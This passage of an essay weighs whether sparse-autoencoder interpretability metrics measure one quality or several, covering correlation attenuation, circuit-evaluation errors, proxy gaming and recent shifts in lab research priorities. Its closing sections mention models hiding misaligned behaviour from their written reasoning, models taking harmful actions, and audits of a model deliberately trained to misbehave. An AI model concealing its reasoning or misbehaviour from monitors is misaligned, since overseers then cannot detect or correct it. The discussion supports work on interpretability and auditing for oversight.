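This effect is called attenuation. Noise spreads out each metric's scores without adding anything that the two metrics share, so the correlation shrinks. If two metrics measure exactly the same quality, their true correlation is 1, but with reliabilities of 0.3 the observed correlation is only √(0.3 × 0.3), or 0.3. Weak agreement therefore doesn't refute the idea of a single quality. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.)

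Averaging over several training runs can separate the two explanations, because it makes each metric more reliable. With S runs of each dictionary, a reliability of r becomes

reliability of the average = S·r / (1 + (S − 1)·r)

Both cases in the table start with an observed correlation of 0.30. In one, the metrics measure the same quality very noisily. In the other, they measure different qualities with a true correlation of 0.5, and each metric has a reliability of 0.6.

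| Runs averaged | Same quality, reliability 0.3 | Different qualities, reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

From one run, nobody could tell these cases apart, but ten runs of enough dictionaries would show a clear difference. If the metrics still agreed only weakly after averaging over many seeds, that would be good evidence against a single quality measured with random noise.

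In Chanin's results for the four Matryoshka variants, the variant accounted for 27% of the variation in one-latent sae-probes scores and 16% in explanation scores. If these shares are used as reliabilities, two metrics that measured exactly the same quality would have an observed correlation of roughly 0.21. But this treats all the change during training as noise. If that change were instead steady progress that affected every variant equally, the reliabilities would be 0.77 and 0.59, and the correlation would be 0.68. The average agreement of +0.08 for these variants is low, but noise alone could produce a value close to it even if the metrics measured the same quality. The +0.44 for more varied dictionaries is even weaker evidence against a single quality.

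Across 246 SAEs, loss recovered and explanation scores have a correlation of −0.66. This is much stronger evidence against interpretability being a single quality than any weak positive correlation, because noise pulls correlations toward zero and can't easily explain a strong negative one.

Interpretability could still be one quality that the metrics measure with consistent biases. An explanation score that favours sparse dictionaries will favour them in every run, so averaging over runs won't remove the bias. The best argument against this is that on artificial data, Chanin's two measures of true quality, direction match and firing match, sometimes peaked at different L0 values. Even when the true features are known, someone has to decide whether it matters more for a latent to point in the right direction or to fire at the right times.

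### When metrics agree for the wrong reason

A high correlation between two metrics can be misleading too. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.8 with L0 and they have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other will be about 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that both measure interpretability.

Something similar probably happens in SAEBench, where loss recovered and RAVEL scores improve as L0 rises, while explanation scores usually fall. The scores may partly reflect a single quantity, the number of active latents.

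Two metrics can also agree across SAEs trained on different models just because both rank the models in the same order. Comparing dictionaries with the same L0 and the same underlying model avoids this problem and the similar one caused by differences in L0.

Metrics can also agree and all be wrong. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports many such cases among circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections inside a model that is supposed to produce one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. To test a circuit, the researchers replaced the signals on all other connections with values from another prompt, with averages or with zeros.

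They then used three metrics to score how well the model still worked: the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, the margin between right and wrong answers in probability, and the same margin in logits. Finally, they tested each circuit on new prompts, measuring how often it gave the same answer as the intact model or, for one task, the correct answer. They compared only circuits of the same size, and they call a circuit worse if it scored lower on this last test.

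| Where the circuits came from | Models | Comparisons | All three scores favoured the worse circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | Pretrained language models | 15,948 | 1,354 (8.5%) |
| Automated search | Small models with known circuits | 45,267 | 3,019 (6.7%) |
| Edits to a reference circuit | Pretrained language models | 151,605 | 5,809 (3.8%) |
| Edits to a reference circuit | Small models with known circuits | 467,958 | 14,864 (3.2%) |

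For the circuits from automated search in pretrained models, KL and the other two scores all ranked the worse circuit higher in about 29% of comparisons, averaged over the three kinds of replacement. Only 144 of these 1,354 shared errors (about 11%) involved a gap of at least 5 percentage points, compared with 41% of the shared errors among the edited circuits in the same models.

The three scores come from the same runs of the same circuits, so anything wrong with those runs affects all of them. Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals, which give the circuit inputs it would never receive in normal use. They chose 100 persistent mistakes and, for each one, searched for a subset of the normal signals that would correct the KL ranking when restored. This worked in 96 cases, and the corrections also held on new prompts. A similar search might also reverse some correct rankings, so the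 result is stronger evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking than that they cause most of the mistakes.

The test that defines the worse circuit is also a proxy. It replaces signals with values from other prompts and checks only whether the final answer matches the intact model's, so a tiny change in probabilities can flip the result. Circuits known in advance to be correct matched the intact model at least 97% of the time, which is reassuring, but the published circuit for one language-model task matched it only 34% of the time.

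Agreement between metrics can be misleading when there is nothing to find. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. They argue that several interpretability methods, including probing, SAEs and causal analysis, can also produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks.

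Some researchers argue that an explanation should be treated as a statistical estimate and tested against explicit alternatives. They also stress identifiability, or whether the data could ever single out one explanation. If several dictionaries explain a model equally well, extra runs will measure their scores more precisely but won't show which one is right.

### One objective and five criteria

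Zhang and Wang think researchers have been adding metrics without first deciding what a dictionary is for. They start with an objective, which is that the latents should work as basic units for explaining a model's behaviour to people. From it they derive five criteria:

- Non-redundancy means that no two latents stand for the same concept.
- Completeness means that every concept has a latent.
- Monosemanticity means that no latent stands for more than one concept.
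- No dead units means that every latent stands for something.
- Per-input sparsity means that only a few latents are active at once.

Together, the first four require a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. Sparsity needs a separate argument, because a dictionary with that match could still use a thousand latents on one input, and nobody could follow an explanation with that many parts.

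It isn't obvious whether these are one quantity or five. A perfect match is a single condition, and at that point the first four criteria are all satisfied together. Real dictionaries fall short in different ways, though. Suppose a layer represents four concepts, French, German, dogs and cats:

| Dictionary | Latents | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | French, German, dogs | Incomplete |
| B | French, German, dogs or cats | One impure latent |
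| C | French, German, dogs, dogs, cats | One redundant latent |
| D | French, German, dogs, cats, one that never fires | One dead latent |

Each dictionary fails only one criterion, and the objective doesn't determine which failure is worst. Someone who wants to detect cats could use dictionary C or D but not A. Someone tracing how the model processes dogs would prefer A to C, because in C the concept might appear under a different latent each time. So one objective has led to several quantities, and ranking imperfect dictionaries still requires knowing what they will be used for.

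Dictionary size links the criteria. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts must be incomplete or impure, and one with more must have redundant or dead latents. If the numbers are equal and each latent stands for one concept, any duplicate leaves another concept without a latent, so the dictionary is redundant exactly when it is incomplete. But Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the right number of concepts for a real model is hard to verify. They also cite Leask and others, who tested whether SAEs find a unique, complete and indivisible set of units and found evidence against all three properties.

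Their list also leaves out causal control. They describe the five criteria as necessary but not sufficient for causal uses, since later layers may not use a latent in the way its description suggests. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. This is a single scale, but it measures the strength of a claim and doesn't show which of two dictionaries is easier to use.

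### When the score becomes the target

If interpretability consists of several qualities, relying on one score can mislead researchers as well as omit information. The clearest case is the frontier. A researcher choosing among the SAEBench designs by loss recovered alone would have rejected Matryoshka, and might never have measured absorption, on which Matryoshka had a large lead.

The design that scores highest on a weak proxy also tends to have a much smaller lead on the quality that matters. If the proxy scores of seven designs follow a bell curve, the highest should be about 1.35 standard deviations above average. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.3 with the quality that matters, that design should be only about 0.4 standard deviations above average on that quality. The rest of its lead comes from whatever else affects the proxy score.

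Training on a proxy is riskier than using it to choose among trained SAEs, because training favors any change that raises the score, whether or not it improves interpretability. One example is blending concepts to improve reconstruction. Another may be feature sharding, where several latents write nearly the same direction in different contexts. Zhang and Wang point out that sharding can reduce the number of dead latents while leaving reconstruction and L0 unchanged. A penalty on dead latents might therefore encourage an SAE to use spare latents as duplicates. The dictionary would look better on most standard measures while representing fewer distinct concepts.

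Training on reconstruction alone doesn't always have this effect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They rewarded accurate reconstruction and did not explicitly reward readable or correct descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training on all three Claude models they tried.

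A likely reason is that the information has to pass through text, and the model writing that text starts as a copy of the one under study, already able to write ordinary language. An SAE's latents have no such starting point. Enough training might still turn the text into a code that people can't read, so it helps that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a separate test, in which AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines.

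### Starting from the problem

Some of the largest interpretability teams now choose their methods in a similar way. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team now tries to solve problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, picks those where it has an advantage over other researchers, and measures progress by experiment. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes work on proxy tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

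Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar announcement on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved toward research that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Its main applied goals are to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its writing and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

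Lindsey gives two practical reasons. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also increasingly has to investigate harmful actions by models, which often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

These choices fit the view that interpretability depends on the purpose, though they don't prove it. A team with urgent problems might make the same choices even if it believed in a single general quality, because it needs an answer before anyone can measure that quality well. The tasks are also still proxies, since a monitor that catches planted misbehaviour in a test may miss misbehaviour that arises on its own.

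Starting from known problems can also undervalue tools that find unexpected ones. Zhang and Wang cite an argument by Peng and others that the strength of SAEs is discovering unknown concepts, which a benchmark of named concepts can't measure. An auditing test can measure this if researchers plant a problem in a model and don't tell the investigators what to look for.
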